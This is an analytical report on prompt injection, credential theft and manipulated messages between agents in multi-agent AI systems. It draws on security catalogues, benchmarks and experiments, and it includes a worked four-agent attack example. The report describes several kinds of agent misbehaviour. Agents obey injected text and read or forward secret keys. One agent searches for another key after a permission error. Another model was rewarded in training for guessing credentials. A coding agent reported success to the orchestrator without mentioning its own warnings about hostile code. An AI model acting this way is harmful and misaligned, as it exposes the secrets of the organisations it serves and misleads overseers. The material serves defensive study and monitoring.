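# Credential-Seeking and Manipulated Messages in Multi-Agent AI Systems: Attack Patterns and How Monitors Recognise Them

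## How agents come to hold secrets and trust each other's messages

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a web browser, a file reader or an email service, and reading the results. In a multi-agent system, several agents share a job and send each other tasks, results and other messages. Organisations use such systems to write software, search documents and answer customers. The agents often need passwords, access keys and personal data for this work, and they also read web pages, emails and documents that strangers wrote.

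Two attack patterns exploit this combination. In one, an attacker tries to make an agent find, read or send out sensitive data. In the other, the attacker writes a message for one agent in order to steer another agent that receives it later. A single attack can involve both, because the agent that reads the attacker's text does not have to be the one that holds the secret.

### How an agent works

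The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, offers a working definition in its issue brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*: a system that uses external tools to pursue a user's goals. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, also require an agent to plan over several steps and update its memory based on the results of its earlier actions.

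A language model takes in text and produces text that continues it. Its context window is the text it can take in at one time. For an agent, this holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and a record of the task so far. To open a file or send an email, the model must write a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its parameters, such as a page address for a browser or a recipient and text for a mail service. Software around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the context window. The model then continues from the longer text, and the cycle repeats until it writes a final answer instead of another tool call.

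A tool's output stays in the model's input for every later step unless the harness removes it. The harness also handles every action, so the Frontier Model Forum regards it as a natural place to log, check and block them.

### Where the credentials are

A credential is a secret that grants access, such as a password, an API key (a string that identifies one program to another) or a session token. An agent that works with private systems needs several of them. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), an American research non-profit's catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, developers often keep these secrets in an agent's configuration files for convenience, although encrypted vaults exist. FINOS's *Credential harvesting via agent tools and storage*, an entry in a threat catalogue from a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists more places, including environment variables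 (named settings that running programs can read), databases and the memory of running processes. An agent with permission to run commands can usually read the same environment variables as the programs it starts.

Some agents never see the secrets they use. The harness can attach a key to a request after the model has written it, which keeps the key out of the context window. If the key is in a file or variable that the model can read, one tool call is enough to bring it into the context window, and the model can then copy it into any later message. An agent without a key of its own may still find other people's. MITRE lists shared drives, code repositories, email, workplace chat and note-taking programs as places where an agent's tools may find credentials.

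Secrets can also move between agents by accident. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives a hypothetical example in which a coding assistant holds a powerful token for managing code repositories. During a handoff, the token leaks to an orchestration agent that should have had few rights. An attacker who can reach only this weaker agent then asks it to delete a private repository or make it public, and the agent uses the leaked token to do so. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

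### Delegation and the two connection standards

In many multi-agent systems, one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task among the others and combines their results. Each agent typically works from its own context window and knows about earlier work only from the message it receives. For example, a coding agent that receives a summary of a web page has not seen the page, so it cannot tell which sentences the summarising agent wrote and which it copied from the page, and it usually cannot check.

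Two standards have made such connections easy to set up. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, gives programs a common way to offer their tools and data to an agent. A program that offers tools this way, called an MCP server, sends the agent a description of each tool and, when the agent calls one, the result. The model reads both as text. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the standard includes controls for granting access task by task, or once only, but that their security depends on how carefully developers implement them. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in 2025, connects agents to each other, including agents from different organisations. An agent describes itself in a standard form called an agent card, which other agents use to decide whether to send it work.

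How far a card can be trusted depends on how well its publisher's identity is checked. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an attacker who registers a fake agent with a copied card. The other agents accept it as a peer and send it coordination messages, which the attacker can then read or change. He calls current arrangements for agent identity and trust "emerging but immature".

### Why a language model may obey the text it reads

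A language model receives instructions, questions, web pages and messages from other agents as one sequence of text. A well-written database program, by contrast, receives commands and data through separate channels, so a customer's name can never run as a command. Markers in the model's text show which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give some parts priority over others. Trained models tend to follow these priorities, but no mechanism inside the model guarantees that it will treat a sentence from a web page as quoted text rather than as an instruction.

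Prompt injection exploits this gap. In direct prompt injection, a user types text that overrides the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read while working, such as a web page, an email or a tool result.

Messages between agents make the problem harder. A developer can train an agent to distrust any instruction it finds on a web page, but the agent still has to take instructions from the orchestrator. When an orchestrator copies a summary of a web page into a task for another agent, untrusted text from the page reaches that agent in a message where it expects instructions.

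The damage an attack can do depends on what the agent can reach. The Frontier Model Forum uses a rule of thumb that practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. In its example, a stranger sends an email assistant a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant collects sensitive mail from the inbox and forwards it to the stranger. Removing any one of the three conditions stops the attack. The assistant could read mail only from known senders, see only part of the inbox, or write only to approved addresses, though each restriction makes it less useful.

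The Forum describes a proposal that no single agent should be able to read strangers' text, access private data and send mail. If the rule is applied to each agent separately, a multi-agent system can pass even when its agents have all three abilities between them. Each agent might have only one of the abilities, but messages between the agents can combine all three.

### The two patterns and their names in security catalogues

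Exfiltration means moving data to a place or party not authorised to have it. In this report, an exfiltration probe is an attempt to find, read or ask for sensitive data, whether or not any of it leaves. Cross-agent message injection is a message that someone sends to one agent, or that one agent passes on, to manipulate another agent that receives it.

The nearest equivalents to "exfiltration probe", which is not a standard term, are two ATLAS techniques. In "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation" (T0086), an attacker gets an agent to put sensitive information in the parameters of a tool that can write or send, so the data leaves in what looks like a normal email or document update. In "AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting" (T0098), an attacker with access to an agent uses its tools to collect credentials from connected sources. A related entry, T0083, covers credentials in the agent's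 own configuration. The broader term is useful for monitoring because it includes searches that find nothing and requests that an agent refuses, which still leave traces in the logs.

The closest counterpart to cross-agent message injection is "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" (ASI07), the seventh of ten risks in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). OWASP is a non-profit foundation known for its rankings of software security risks. Sotiropoulos describes ASI07 as a lack of encryption, authentication or checks on meaning, which lets attackers alter messages, replay old ones or manipulate the receiving agent's goals. The entry only partly matches cross-agent message injection, because much of it concerns forged or altered messages, which signatures can expose. When an honest orchestrator forwards a poisoned summary, the message is genuine and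 unaltered, so its signature would be valid. Sotiropoulos also mentions under ASI01, "Agent Goal Hijack", that instructions can be hidden in output from other agents, so cross-agent message injection spans two OWASP entries.

MITRE has added the techniques numbered T0075 to T0115 to ATLAS since April 2025, but in the July 2026 release none of them is specific to messages between agents. The closest is a form of context poisoning in which one malicious message in a shared chat channel changes how an agent later behaves towards the other participants.

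An entry in such a catalogue shows that specialists recognise a pattern and can describe it. ATLAS also gives a rough grade of evidence, using three levels defined in MITRE's *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" means a technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a red-team exercise (a staged attack by testers) or on a realistic system, and "Realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. MITRE grades exfiltration through tools as Realized and both credential entries as Demonstrated.

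The grades don't measure how often an attack happens, since one incident is enough for the top grade. PromptRiskDB's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, which reproduces the ATLAS entry and its case studies, lists four exercises by security researchers and one incident, in which a counterfeit mail tool secretly copied users' emails to an attacker. PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* lists two cases, both exercises.

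The OWASP list needs similar care. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners with developing it. In their launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the risks are not theoretical, but they give named cases for only six of the ten, and none for Insecure Inter-Agent Communication. A risk's rank also doesn't show how many incidents have been recorded. OWASP's separate list for language-model applications put prompt injection first in August 2026, but Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) that a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP attributes the low count to security teams working hard against injection, so that fewer clean cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried it.

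The growth of the catalogues is just as ambiguous. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies from one joint project with industry. The project also made it easier for outsiders to submit entries, and ATLAS moved to monthly releases, so some of the increase may reflect better collection.

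Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored 16 security frameworks on a three-point scale against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's agent work had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. Data leakage was one of the two weakest areas, with a mean score of 1.34 across the frameworks, when the researchers expected at least 2. A generative AI model produced the threat list and a certified specialist reviewed it, so the scores measure how well the frameworks cover conceivable threats. Research papers are no better a guide to what attackers actually do. Hossain and colleagues found that 66% of the 85 papers they reviewed dealt with attacks on what an agent takes in, such as prompt injection, and only 4.7% with attacks on its actions, such as tool misuse.

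### An example with four agents

An invented example makes the traces of each attack pattern easier to see. A small software company runs a system of four agents. The research agent can read public web pages. The orchestrator assigns work and passes on results. The coding agent can read and edit the company's code and run tests, and an environment variable on its machine holds the key to a test server. The mail agent can send email to any address.

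An employee asks the system to find out whether a payment library has changed, update the company's code to match and email a short report to the team leader. In the innocent run, the research agent reads the library's documentation and the job proceeds as the employee intended. In the hostile run, an attacker tries to obtain the key by adding a passage to a page that the research agent reads.

| Point in the log | Innocent run | Hostile run |
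|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | Task, account name, time | The same |
| Research agent's tool call | Fetch of a documentation page, with its text as the result | The same kind of fetch; the text includes a passage aimed at AI agents |
| Research agent's message to the orchestrator | Summary of the changes to the library | Summary with an extra step unrelated to the changes |
| Orchestrator's message to the coding agent | Task and summary | Task and summary, with the extra step now among the instructions |
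| Coding agent's tool calls | Reads of source files, an edit, a test run that logs in to the test server | The same calls, plus a read of the variable that holds the key |
| Coding agent's message to the orchestrator | List of edits and test results | The same, plus a string in the format of a key |
| Orchestrator's message to the mail agent | Report and the team leader's address | Report with the string, and a second address |
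| Mail agent's tool call | One email inside the company | One email inside the company and one to an unknown outside address |

The cross-agent message injection happens in the two messages that carry the extra step from the research agent to the coding agent, both of which come from genuine members of the system. The exfiltration probe begins when the coding agent reads the variable, and it still counts as a probe if the agent then withholds the value or the mail server blocks the outside address. A test that counts only delivered emails would record that run as a failed attack, even though a monitor (a program or model that inspects messages and tool calls) would have had several chances to raise an alarm.

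Every agent in the hostile run has permission to make the tool calls it makes. Using the key is also normal, since the innocent test run logs in to the server too, but there the test program picks up the key by itself and the value never enters a message. The hostile run is unusual because the key's value appears in text and goes to a new recipient. Real logs are less clear-cut than the table. If the company kept its key in a configuration file next to the library's version number, the coding agent would have a good reason to open the file in both runs, so an alarm on every read would often be false.

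To trace the attack from the page to the email, an investigator needs the messages, the tool calls, and some record of which message led to which. Sotiropoulos therefore advises operators to log everything with provenance, a record of where each item came from. Nguyen and colleagues note that the screens people use to supervise agents tend to show each agent's tools separately, so no single view contains the whole chain. On such a screen, the company would see a coding agent reading a variable and a mail agent sending mail, with nothing to connect them. Full logs also create a risk, because the log of the hostile run will contain the key unless the operator masks secrets.

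### Four origins of a probe

The probe in the table starts with content that an attacker planted. Three other things can cause the same read, and in those cases the evidence is elsewhere in the log.

The attacker may be the employee, who has permission to use the system but not to see the key. The employee can ask the agent for the key directly or disguise the request as part of a task. MITRE notes that agents may have access to data that their users cannot reach directly, which gives the employee a reason to ask. In this case the web page contains nothing malicious, and the log differs from the innocent run at the request in the first row.

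With injected content, the user is innocent and the attack enters through something an agent read. MITRE describes planted text that sits in a ticketing system or shared document until an agent processes it, and that can affect several users in the meantime. The log of a single run would show where the text came in but not who planted it, which may have happened long before.

A compromised agent is one that is following an attacker's instructions. Injected content can compromise an agent within a single run, as it does in the table, so the two origins overlap. Reserving the label "compromised agent" for cases where the cause of the probe predates the run helps in tracing an attack. For example, someone may have changed the coding agent's configuration or planted false entries in its memory. In these cases, the request, the page and the incoming messages all look normal, but the coding agent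 still reads the key. According to MITRE, a change to a configuration file can outlast a single agent and affect every agent that shares the file. A compromised agent can also send manipulated messages, including ones that spread from agent to agent.

The last possibility involves no attacker. Suppose the test run fails because the coding agent's account lacks a permission, and the agent searches the machine for another key so it can finish the job. The Frontier Model Forum treats it as a security risk in its own right when an agent pursues a harmless request in a way the user did not intend. The log shows an error message just before the search and no suspicious text earlier. The agent is also more likely to use what it finds than to send it to an outsider. A monitor that looks only for injected instructions will miss the episode. One that watches for unexpected credential reads will catch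 it, but the read alone won't show that there was no attacker.

Data can also leave the system without any probing by an agent. MITRE describes tools whose own code causes the harm, such as a mail tool that sends the requested message but adds a hidden recipient. This works without any model following a malicious instruction. In the example, the mail agent's tool call would be identical to the one in the innocent run, and the extra recipient would appear only in the mail server's records.

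## Controlled tests of credential and data theft

In a controlled test, researchers plant the secret and the hostile text, so they know in advance which text is hostile and what the attacker wants. Someone reading the log of a real incident has to work these out. Researchers can also repeat the same attack on many models. Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring rule.

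### How researchers build a benchmark

A benchmark for data theft starts with a simulated workplace. *AgentDojo* (2024), which several later studies reuse, has four: a bank, a travel-booking service, a team chat, and an office with email, calendar and files. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, the agent's tools read and change the data in these workplaces, so an email or a payment leaves a record that researchers can check afterwards.

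Each test case combines a legitimate task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask the agent to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to the team leader, while the attacker wants it to send the secret, in this case the calendar, to an outside server. The researchers put the attacker's text where a stranger's words would naturally appear, such as the body of an email, and surround it with realistic content.

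AgentDojo scores a run with short programs that inspect the workplace at the end, for example to check whether an email was sent. These programs return the same result every time, whereas a language model acting as judge can make mistakes. AgentDojo also includes runs in which the user openly asks for what the attacker wants. If an agent can't export a calendar for its own user, its failure to export one for an attacker is little evidence that it is secure.

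A test can also overstate how often attacks succeed. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) notes that a model may choose the attacker's tool even when nobody has told it to. The paper therefore adds two unrelated tools to each test, so that a model choosing at random would less often seem to obey the attacker.

### Attack success and task completion

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. Task completion is the share of runs in which the agent finishes the user's legitimate task. Either number alone can be misleading. For example, an agent that refuses to open any email has an attack success rate of zero for email attacks, but it can't summarise an inbox. *StepGuard* (2026), which tests a model that checks tool calls before they run, therefore measures both on AgentDojo.

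Task completion is a harder test when some of the instructions in outside content are useful. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* also uses, includes helpful instructions from third parties, along with longer tasks in shopping, code repositories and daily life. In the four-agent example, the payment library's documentation might tell programmers to change a setting before they upgrade. An agent that ignores every instruction on a web page would resist the attacker's passage, but it would also skip the settings change and break the company's code.

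Researchers must also decide how far an attack has to get before it counts. According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), WASP, a benchmark for web agents, reports partial progress separately from completed attacks. Partial progress can include a probe that finds a secret but fails to send it.

### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is one of the first large benchmarks of this kind. It has 1,054 test cases built from 17 tools that serve the user and 62 that serve the attacker. Some attacks aim to harm the user immediately. Others aim to steal private data, which the agent must first obtain and then send to the attacker.

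The researchers tested 30 agents. When GPT-4 was prompted to write out its reasoning before each action, 24% of the attacks against it succeeded. That rate covers both kinds of attack, not data theft alone. It nearly doubled when the researchers reinforced the attacker's instructions with a stock hacking prompt.

AgentDojo followed a few months later with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, and a later count gives over 900 combinations of user task and attacker's goal. Its main advance was a working environment in which an agent can take several steps and change things. AgentDojo describes its own attacks as relatively simple, with stronger ones expected from others. Both benchmarks are now mainly useful for comparing defences, and their original scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

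### What current models withstand

Developers now publish injection tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results from an outside benchmark and several tougher tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade in November, so the figures here describe a model one version old.

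The security firm Gray Swan built and ran the outside benchmark with the British and American government testing institutes and model developers. It has 37 scenarios in which an attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as the theft of private data, the destruction of data or an unauthorised payment. Gray Swan took 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, choosing ones that worked against several models.

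Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. The single-attempt figure comes from five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 4.8% of the time with fifteen attempts. The rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most others.

These numbers allow only a rough comparison between companies. The Claude models ran with safety filters that can pass a risky request to an older model, while Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other models through their public services, with whatever safeguards those include. Anthropic also left out models that contestants had attacked directly, because attackers often tailor their texts to a particular model. The exclusion is sensible, but it means that Anthropic, which had the best results, also chose which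 results to publish.

Anthropic's tougher tests in coding and on graphical interfaces use an adaptive attacker, a program from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. The browser test uses attacks that testers developed against an older model. All results below are for Fable 5.1.

| Setting and attacker | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
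|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts; 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 200 | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts; 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Graphical interface, adaptive attacker | 200 | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Web browser, attacks from an older model | 10 | 2.64% of attempts; 10 of 110 scenarios | No successes in 110 scenarios |

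The safeguard in the first three rows is a detector that checks tool results for injected instructions. The browser test adds a second filter that blocks dangerous tool calls.

The high coding figures are a side effect of a separate safety filter for cybersecurity content, which sent about 64% of the requests in the stronger test to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack went through that model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 might not have resisted the other attacks, since the filter may have diverted the most dangerous requests. The figure for the whole system is the relevant one for a company that uses the product, because its agents will be switched to the older model too.

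Results also vary with the setting, and which setting is safer can differ between models. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported that all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. On a graphical interface, where the agent views a screen and clicks, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Seven months later, the graphical interface was the safer setting for Fable 5.1.

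### How a small rate grows over repeated attempts

An attacker who can plant one hostile email can usually plant many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in earlier attempts, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Gray Swan's figures for an earlier model provide a check on this formula. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The formula therefore gives a success rate of 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or about 38%, for ten attempts and about 99% for a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

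The gap arises because 4.7% is an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose that attempts succeed 9.4% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average is still 4.7%, but the chance of at least one success is about 31% after ten attempts and can never exceed 50%. The formula therefore tends to overstate the risk when someone applies a benchmark's average rate to one target. It can also understate the risk if the attacker learns from each failure. A defender who notices the failures can lower the risk again.

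An attacker can spread repeated attempts across many targets. Anthropic gives the example of one hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes, each with an agent that summarises the mail. At a success rate of 0.1%, the attacker would average one success, whether or not the attempts are independent.

### AgentLeak and the channels inside a system

The tests described so far score what an agent does to its surroundings. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) also measures where sensitive data travels inside the system. It has 1,000 scenarios, split equally between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario includes a private record. The median record has 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needs about three. For example, an agent booking an appointment needs the patient's name and preferences but not the diagnosis. Two experts in each area judged which fields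 were necessary, and any other field that appears in a channel counts as a leak.

Half of the scenarios have no attacker. In a quarter, the attacker controls outside content such as a web page, and in the remaining quarter the attacker already controls a tool or an agent. The researchers ran every scenario on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegates to a worker. This gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs. They tracked final answers, messages between the agents and shared memory in all scenarios, but checked tool arguments (the parameters of tool calls) only in a sample of 100 scenarios per model.

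| Channel | Share of runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final answer, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory of the two agents | 46.7% |
| Any of the three two-agent channels | 68.9% |
| Tool arguments (sample only) | 62% to 86%, depending on the model |

An auditor who read only the final answers would have judged two agents safer than one. In 2,076 of the two-agent runs, sensitive data leaked inside the system but did not appear in the final answer. These were 41.7% of all runs and about 60% of the runs with a leak. The abstract understates the gap by giving 41.7% as the share of violations that such an audit misses.

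Every model leaked more in messages than in final answers, though the rates varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 28.1% of message channels and 3.3% of final answers, compared with 96.2% and 47.5% for Mistral Large. GPT-4o had the largest gap between the two, at 76.8% and 17.2%. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that its training focused on text that users see. They also mention a simpler explanation, that agents tend to pass on the full context of a task when they delegate it.

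Tool arguments matter more for theft than internal messages because they can carry data straight to an outside service. In more than 65% of the sampled scenarios, data leaked through tool arguments or logs but not through the final answer. Logs leaked data more often than tool arguments did, because they recorded the agent's reasoning about data it then decided not to send.

Most of these leaks are cases where one agent told another more than it needed to know and no outsider saw the data, so the rates do not measure successful theft. AgentLeak makes this distinction and treats oversharing as a breach of data-minimisation rules that also gives a later attacker more to steal. In the four-agent example, its method would count a leak as soon as the coding agent sent the key to the orchestrator, whether or not an email followed.

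Attackers also made little difference to the main results. Messages leaked sensitive data in 69.3% of runs with no attacker, 70.6% with hostile outside content and 66.3% with a compromised component. El Yagoubi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that attacks raise leakage well above its level without an attack, and report an attack success rate of 79.9%. They count an attack as successful if any sensitive field leaks through any channel. Since that happens in most runs without an attacker, the 79.9% mainly reflects how often these agents leak data even when no one attacks them.

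The choice of scenarios had a larger effect. In a smaller test of four popular software frameworks, again without attackers, messages leaked in 28% to 35% of runs. The researchers attribute the difference to the attacks in the main test, but that test had a leak rate of 69.3% even without attackers, so something else about the scenarios or the set-up must explain it. The ranking of the channels is more reliable than any single percentage.

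The researchers also built a filter that removed unnecessary fields from messages and shared memory, and tested it on 120 scenarios. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly where the agents had a good reason to share data. In a separate set of 50 scenarios that banned all sharing of sensitive data, agents completed only 35% to 65% of tasks. How much protection reduces task completion depends heavily on how well the filter identifies the fields a task needs.

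The leaks were hard to detect. On a labelled test set, a search for planted marker strings caught 8% of them, and adding patterns for card numbers and similar formats raised this to 18%. Most of the rest were paraphrases, such as a sentence about diabetes treatment in place of a diagnosis code, and detecting them required a language model. The full detector missed about 7% of leaks and wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless passages. These proportions probably don't hold for credentials, because a thief needs the exact text of a password to use it.

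AgentLeak's private records contain items such as diagnoses, salaries and account numbers rather than access keys. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) tests credential theft, but on a small scale and without tool arguments, where agents often use credentials. AgentLeak is also limited to English, pairs of agents and models that were already old when the tests ended in January 2026. It measures where data goes, not whether one agent can mislead another.

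### Why real exposure may be higher or lower

Tests with a fixed set of attacks tend to understate how vulnerable a model is to adaptive ones. In the coding part of Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, an attacker with fifteen attempts had a 0.3% chance of success against Fable 5.1. The adaptive attacker, with 200 attempts, broke 31 of 40 coding scenarios, and its stronger version broke 38. The scenarios and the number of attempts differ, so the type of attacker doesn't account for the whole gap.

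The adaptive test may instead overstate the risk. Gray Swan trained its attack program on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agents. The target could also notice any one of 200 attempts. But Gray Swan trained the program against earlier Claude models and didn't let it adjust to Fable 5.1, so someone who practised on Fable 5.1 might do better.

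Simulated workplaces can exaggerate the danger too. To test whether an agent will send out a secret, the designer has to give it access to the secret and a tool that can send it. At a company that restricts either the access or the tool, the same injected instruction would fail even if the model obeyed it. A careless company, however, might give its agents more access than any benchmark does.

The artificial setting can also change how a model behaves. Anthropic found signs that Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, sometimes recognised a test without saying so in its written reasoning. A model that suspects a test might handle a planted secret more cautiously than a real one, or more carelessly because it assumes nothing is at stake.

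Injection benchmarks also miss probes that have no attacker behind them, because an attack success rate counts only goals that an attacker has set. For example, while Anthropic was training Mythos 5.1, some of its computer-use exercises accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and the behaviour spread to other exercises. The company then audited the exercises and removed the faulty ones from later training runs.

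## Controlled tests of manipulated messages between agents

Many security researchers suspect that an agent obeys another agent more readily than a user or a document. To test this fairly, they would have to send the same request, in the same words, from each source. They also suspect that a group of agents is easier to attack than a single agent. Testing that would require giving both the same model, tools and task. Few experiments meet either standard, and most used models that developers have since replaced.

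### Early experiments

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues built an AI worm, a set of instructions that copied itself between different users' email assistants. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, then tested self-copying instructions among the agents of a single system. One agent received a hostile document, and each agent that obeyed the instructions in it repeated them in its output for the next agent to read. To steal data, the attack had to take over at least three agents: one that read the document, one that could open a file of personal records and one that could write code to send the records out. The researchers compared the attack with a version that did not copy itself.

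Whether copying helped depended on how much of the message history the agents could see. When each agent saw only part of it, the non-copying version rarely got past the second agent, so it was of little use for data theft. When all agents shared the full history, the non-copying version stole data slightly more often than the copying version in groups of more than three agents. Lee and Tiwari suggest that copying added work to an already complicated task. Copying also leaves an obvious trace, because the same passage appears in one message after another.

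The attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the attacks that failed, GPT-4o ignored the hostile text in 66% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually botched the attacker's instructions instead. Lee and Tiwari describe GPT-4o as better at recognising attacks on this basis, but the percentages exclude successful attacks and so don't measure overall resistance.

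In simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that met in random pairs, the instructions spread from one agent to all the others within about 5 turns in the smallest town and 11 in the largest. This happened only when the text also manipulated the scores that determine which memories an agent recalls; otherwise, the infection soon died out.

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, studied an attack on the orchestrator's choice of which agent to call next. The attacker's web page imitated an error report. The agent that read the page passed the report on as if it were true, and the orchestrator then had an agent run the attacker's program. The researchers tested five set-ups from the popular frameworks AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. With GPT-4o, the web attack succeeded in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the set-up. Three older styles of injected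 text succeeded at most 1% of the time.

The paper also gives averages of 45% to 64% across all its models, but the AutoGen results for web and local files seem to be swapped. The model-by-model figures give web averages of about 49% to 77%.

GPT-4o never ran such a program when a user openly asked for it. In the attack, some agents recognised the danger, but the group went ahead anyway. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent wrote warnings beside the hostile code, and these appear in the log. But it reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning them, and the orchestrator then told it to run the code.

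Triedman and colleagues tested data theft only on CrewAI, because the other two frameworks did not support the extra data sources the attack needed. When every agent ran on GPT-4o, the attacker obtained the user's personal data in 27% of web trials and 37% of local-file trials. Attempts to run the attacker's program succeeded more often (62% and 68%), probably because they took fewer steps. Other combinations of GPT-4o and its smaller version gave data-theft rates from 3% to 65%.

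These results show that a plausible error report works much better than older injection texts. The researchers did not give the same error report to a single agent, so the results don't show how much the group contributed. Success also varied with the delivery method. On MetaGPT with GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 90% of the time from a web page and 8% from a local file. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested in both studies.

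### Do agents obey a peer more readily?

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes trust in multi-agent systems as flowing downwards, with agents carrying out an orchestrator's instructions without independently checking them. If models give any agent's message the same authority as an orchestrator's, they might carry out a request from a peer that they would refuse from a user.

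The best-known evidence for this comes from *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025). Writers often cite an early version, which tested 17 models, as showing that 82% obeyed a request from another agent that they had refused from a user. In the latest version, which tested 18 models, 17 (94.4%) ran malware when the instruction came from a user, 15 (83.3%) when it came from hidden text in a document, and all 18 when it came from another agent.

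However, few of these models behaved differently across the three tests, and fifteen failed all of them. The evidence that models obey a peer after resisting another source therefore comes from only Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3. All three resisted the document, but only Llama 4 also refused the user.

The scoring also gives a model that obeyed once the same label as one that always obeyed. Lupinacci and colleagues tried six wordings up to three times each, and called a model "vulnerable" if one of as many as 18 attempts succeeded. Results for single wordings are more informative. The most effective one worked on all the models when a peer agent sent it, but on only 78% when it was placed in a document. Such rates vary widely between set-ups, and *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports 31% for attacks through messages between agents.

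It is also unclear whether trust in peers caused the difference. The harmful command came with urgent, manipulative language in the user's message and the document, but the peer sent only the command. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out such commands. The peer's request may have succeeded because it looked like routine work, and the same words from a user might have worked just as well.

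A follow-up with three of the models supports this reading. The researchers replaced the agent's general computer access with a tool for a single network check. The attack still worked when it came from a user or a document, but it failed when it came from a peer, because the receiving agent used only the part of the message that the check required. With a more flexible tool, the peer attack worked again on all three models, so the limits of the tool mattered more than the sender. All 18 models date from November 2024 to July 2025, and most have successors.

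*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the information about the sender more carefully and used newer models. Each agent read a claim, for example that a manager had approved an expense, and decided whether to request a payment or another protected action. The claim could be true or false, and the agent could not check it. The table shows how often agents requested the action when the claim was false.

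| Model | Unsigned claim | Claim with a verified sender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 50.0% | 0% |

Proof of identity did not make any of the three models more compliant. In an earlier experiment with different tasks, giving the sender both a verified identity and delegated authority raised compliance with false claims by 33 to 42 percentage points for Claude and 33 to 38 for Nemotron. Compliance rose by similar amounts when the claim was true, so the agents relied more on the sender without getting better at spotting false claims. The comparison suggests that authority matters more than identity, though the difference in tasks makes this uncertain.

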